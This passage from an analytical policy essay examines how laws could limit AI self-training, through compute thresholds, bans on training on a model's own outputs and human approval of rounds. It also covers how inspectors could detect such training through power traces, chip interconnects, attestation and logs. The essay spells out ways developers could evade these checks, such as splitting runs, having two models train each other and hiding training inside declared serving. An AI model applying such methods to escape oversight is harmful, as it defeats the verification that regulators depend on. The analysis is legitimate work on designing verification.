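The effect of a limit on computing power depends heavily on the details of the rule. Scher and colleagues define a training run to include reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play", and they count operations in any number format, so AlphaZero's integer arithmetic would be included. Their full draft sets a separate limit for models that already exist when the agreement begins. Developers could train these further with up to $10^{23}$ operations, but would need approval above $10^{22}$. The firm in case 3 could therefore fine-tune gpt-oss-120B on many millions of customer replies without approval.

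The same allowance is large enough for case 4 on an older frontier model. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight, and training on it takes six. For a model with 32 billion weights, $10^{23}$ operations would cover generating and training on about 39 million responses of 10,000 tokens each, enough to go through 200,000 problems twelve times with 16 responses per problem each time. A developer who wanted more could split the work into several runs and call them separate, unless the law required their operations to be added together.

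A ban on models that supply both their tasks and their verifier would cover almost nothing. In cases 1 and 5, the model supplies the tasks but not the verifier. Case 6 might qualify if the model also chose the tasks and the checks for its successor. Loops such as J-Zero come closer to qualifying, but their developers could probably avoid the ban by adding a few textbook problems or using a second model as the judge. A ban on models that supply either one would cover cases 1 and 5, putting a chess program in the same category as a frontier model.

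Requiring human approval for every round would forbid AlphaZero's continual updates but allow a model to design its successor, provided that an engineer signs off on the finished plan. Approving individual updates would also mean little in practice. In Sheng and colleagues' mathematics training run, each of 1,000 updates used 4,096 responses. At one minute per response, a person would need 68 hours to read the responses for one update. Developers would soon approve updates without reading them, or define the whole run as one round.

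A rule against models changing their successors' training would come closest to addressing what most supporters of a ban fear. It would cover case 6 but not cases 1 to 4. Case 5 is arguable, because the tasks a model writes affect its own later training. An engineer could most easily evade the rule by asking the model for ten training plans, choosing one and presenting it as their own. An inspector would then have to find out how much of the thinking the engineer did.

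Measuring the pace of improvement avoids that question, but which systems the rule covers depends on the measure chosen. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish in four hours, so a rule about each system's progress at its own task would apply to chess programs first. A rule based on general tests would exclude them and would cover cases 4 to 6 only when progress was fast enough. A company could delay its tests, choose ones on which its models improve slowly, or leave its best unreleased model out of the calculation. Even without any attempt to mislead, the estimates for Anthropic varied widely with the assumptions behind the index.

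Amodei's fifth principle would instead let authorities block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety and security, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This is closer to the reason for slowing down, but a regulator would need to reliably measure safety as well as ability.

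### Two models that train each other

Suppose the law simply forbids a model to train on its own outputs. A developer has two models, A and B, and each solves the baker's problem a quarter of the time. (The success rates in this example are invented.)

1. A writes eight solutions, and the answer key accepts the two that reach 27.
2. B trains on those two, along with accepted solutions to thousands of other problems. It now solves the baker's problem half the time.
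3. B writes eight solutions, and the key accepts four.
4. A trains on those four and on B's other accepted solutions. It now solves the problem three times in four, and the cycle starts again.

Both models improve, and neither has trained on anything it wrote. To compare this with ordinary self-training, let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the two policies, and let $r(y)$ again be 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. Training on A's accepted responses moves B's weights in the direction

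$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_A}\left[r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_B(y \mid x)\right].$$

If B starts as an exact copy of A, their policies are equal, so this is the same average step B would have taken on its own responses. If A trains on B's responses at the same time, it takes that step too. The models therefore stay the same on average, so the next exchange also has the effect of self-training. Random differences between batches would gradually make the models diverge, but the developer could make a new copy whenever that became a problem.

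The models don't have to be copies. The lower bound that explained ReST-EM works for accepted solutions from any source. Let $q_A$ be A's policy after removing its wrong responses, and let $p_B$ be B's chance of success. Then

$$\log p_B \geq -\mathrm{KL}(q_A \,\|\, \pi_B).$$

If B is unlikely to produce A's solutions, the distance on the right might be 3, which guarantees only a 5% chance of success. Fine-tuning B on those solutions reduces the distance and so raises the guaranteed chance, whichever model wrote them.

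Experiments by Sheng and colleagues support half of this cycle. They saved the responses that a 1.7-billion-weight model wrote during reinforcement learning, then trained a different model with 0.6 billion weights on them. On two sets of mathematics problems, the smaller model did about as well as one trained on fresh responses from the finished larger model. They did not try the other half, which is training the larger model on the smaller one's responses. That should help if B can solve some problems that A usually fails, but A will gain little if B solves only what A already does reliably.

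Lawmakers could treat models with a common ancestor as one model, which would cover the copies. The developer could then use two separately pretrained models. If the law treated all of one company's models as one, two companies could exchange outputs. A ban on every cycle that returns to the first model would still allow a chain in which A trains B, B trains C and C trains D. To stop the chain, the law would have to forbid training on any model's selected outputs. That would outlaw ordinary distillation, and it could create problems for pretraining too, since web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text.

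InfoCom lists stricter measures against distillation among Amodei's proposals for keeping the American lead over China. Such measures might hinder an exchange between rival companies, but they would not affect one between two models in the same company.

### Why self-training resembles serving users

An inspector observing reinforcement learning from outside a data centre would mostly see text being generated. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how long each stage took for models with 32 billion weights. With responses of up to 16,000 tokens, generation took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a programming model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%. *SortedRL* (2026) gives a lower figure of up to 70% of computational resources at 16,000 tokens, so the share depends on the system as well as the length of the responses.

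Generation's share of the arithmetic can be smaller than these figures suggest. By the rule of thumb above, a loop that trains on every response uses only a quarter of its operations to generate them. That share rises to 73% if the developer trains on only one response in eight, as in rejection sampling. Generation is slow because the chips must reload the weights from memory as they write each token, which leaves much of their capacity for arithmetic unused. Generation's share of a run could therefore be very different under a law that counts operations than under one that counts chip hours.

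Serving users involves the same kind of generation as reinforcement learning, often with the same software. But reinforcement learning goes through the same problems 50 to 100 times, and He and colleagues found that 75% to 95% of the tokens in a response could be reused from the previous pass. Chips that finish early also have to wait for the longest response. In one step, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation stage. An inspector could look for these idle periods, but the system that He and colleagues built is designed to remove them, because idle chips waste money.

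### What chip monitoring could show

Power use offers another clue. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models training as a regular rhythm in power use, with a slower rhythm for fine-tuning. Serving has no such rhythm because requests join and leave the batch at every step. In the model, serving makes power fluctuate more than training does at the relevant frequencies, but its pattern stands out about a tenth as clearly. Self-training alternates long periods of generation with short bursts of training. *SortedRL* puts a typical generation step for a 32-billion-weight model at 15 to 20 minutes, so the bursts could be far apart. Researchers are already preparing for deliberate concealment. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of electrical current from an NVIDIA H200 chip and cites recordings of training episodes hidden in what the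 operator declared as serving.

Connections between chips may reveal more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips training a model together have to exchange updates, while chips serving users can work on separate requests. Slow connections would still allow chips to serve users but make large-scale training impractical. According to the survey, advances in distributed training could defeat this method.

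Self-training also lets a developer generate responses in a large serving centre and train on them elsewhere. In the 64-chip run that He and colleagues describe, everything except generation took about 9% of the time. If the work could be divided in proportion, six chips could handle that part. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring only for clusters with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Their draft would still forbid this arrangement, because it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover the connection. Sending 32 billion updated weights to the serving centre every 15 minutes would take about 0.6 gigabits per second, which an ordinary data-centre link could easily carry.

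One of the draft's other measures could reveal the changing weights. The operator would declare what its chips were doing, and inspectors would rerun some of that work. If the operator claimed to be serving a fixed model, the inspectors' results would stop matching the operator's once training had changed the model. This works less well for a loop like STaR, which keeps the same weights for a whole round. During the round, the operator is running the declared model, and only later training on its responses would break the rule.

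*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that issue signed certificates for their work. The certificates could record how much computation a run used, distinguish pretraining from later training and serving, or confirm properties of the training data. Scher and colleagues think remote controls that could withstand a competent state are two to five years away. Until then, they want inspectors to have physical access, along with cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these methods did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

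### What training logs could show

With complete records, an inspector could see what sensors can't detect, such as where each task came from, which model answered it, how the verifier judged the answer and how often the weights changed. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a developer planning a run above $10^{22}$ operations would first have to hand over all the training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would need to approve the run in writing at the site, and would also check the code against a list of permitted techniques. A government could ban self-training specifically by leaving it off that list, which would be more precise than using a general phrase such as "AI that can train itself".

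But records are useful only if they are complete and honest, and an inspector cannot tell from a worked solution who wrote it. Sheng and colleagues show how little a developer would need to conceal. They took the responses, both right and wrong, from the last of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps and repeatedly trained the original model on them. On three tests, it scored within one percentage point of the model trained for all 1,000 steps. To an inspector, this would look like ordinary fine-tuning on 4,096 worked solutions. A smaller model, tested on school mathematics, needed the last 50 batches of responses, rather than just one, to come equally close.

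Developers normally discard these responses after each update, so a law would have to require them to keep a copy. That copy would be worth stealing, because anyone who obtained it could reproduce much of the benefit of the run without having the finished weights or the answer key, and without paying to generate the responses.

### What people inside a company could show

A power sensor could detect few traces of case 6, because the model is only answering engineers' requests. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. They want an agreement before models can do such research, partly because controls on the use of models would be more invasive.

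Someone who works alongside the engineers has a better chance of noticing a breach. Amodei wants evaluators to have the same access as employees, and NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that he compares this to bank supervision. The evaluators could read internal discussions, ask who designed a training run and check whether a new model had worked on its successor during the waiting period. They would still have to make difficult judgments, because safety work is exempt from the wait and the same improvement to a training method can make a model both safer and more capable.

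Evaluators also can't see a project that the company hides from them or runs somewhere else. To find such projects, Scher and colleagues rely on intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers, and whistleblowers, who would receive protection and offers of asylum. Their draft also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access to the suspected site within 24 hours. Such an inspection could find a hall full of undeclared chips, but it would be much less likely to find a file of 4,096 responses that somebody had already copied.

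### Small runs

None of these measures would reliably detect small-scale self-training. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) applied GRPO to a model with 1.5 billion weights on four A40s, which are older NVIDIA chips. In models of this size and twice this size, about 80% of the improvement came in the first pass through the MATH problems.

Such a run can take little computing power and money. Suppose the model writes eight responses of 1,000 tokens to each of 7,500 problems and trains on them all. By a rough calculation, one pass takes about $7 \times 10^{17}$ operations and twenty take $1.4 \times 10^{19}$, which is one seven-hundredth of the amount at which the MIRI draft would require approval. A single H100 working at a tenth of its rated speed would finish the first pass in two hours and all twenty in less than two days. Scher and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $31,000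 in 2025, and renting one for two days would cost far less.

Scher and colleagues' draft deliberately leaves out runs of this size. They expect data centres with 10,000 H100s to be fairly easy to find and those with fewer than 100 to be difficult, and they cite the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. The small runs are harmless for now, but they also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued for four years, a run of $10^{22}$ operations would achieve what takes about $8 \times 10^{23}$ today, close to the level at which their draft bans training.
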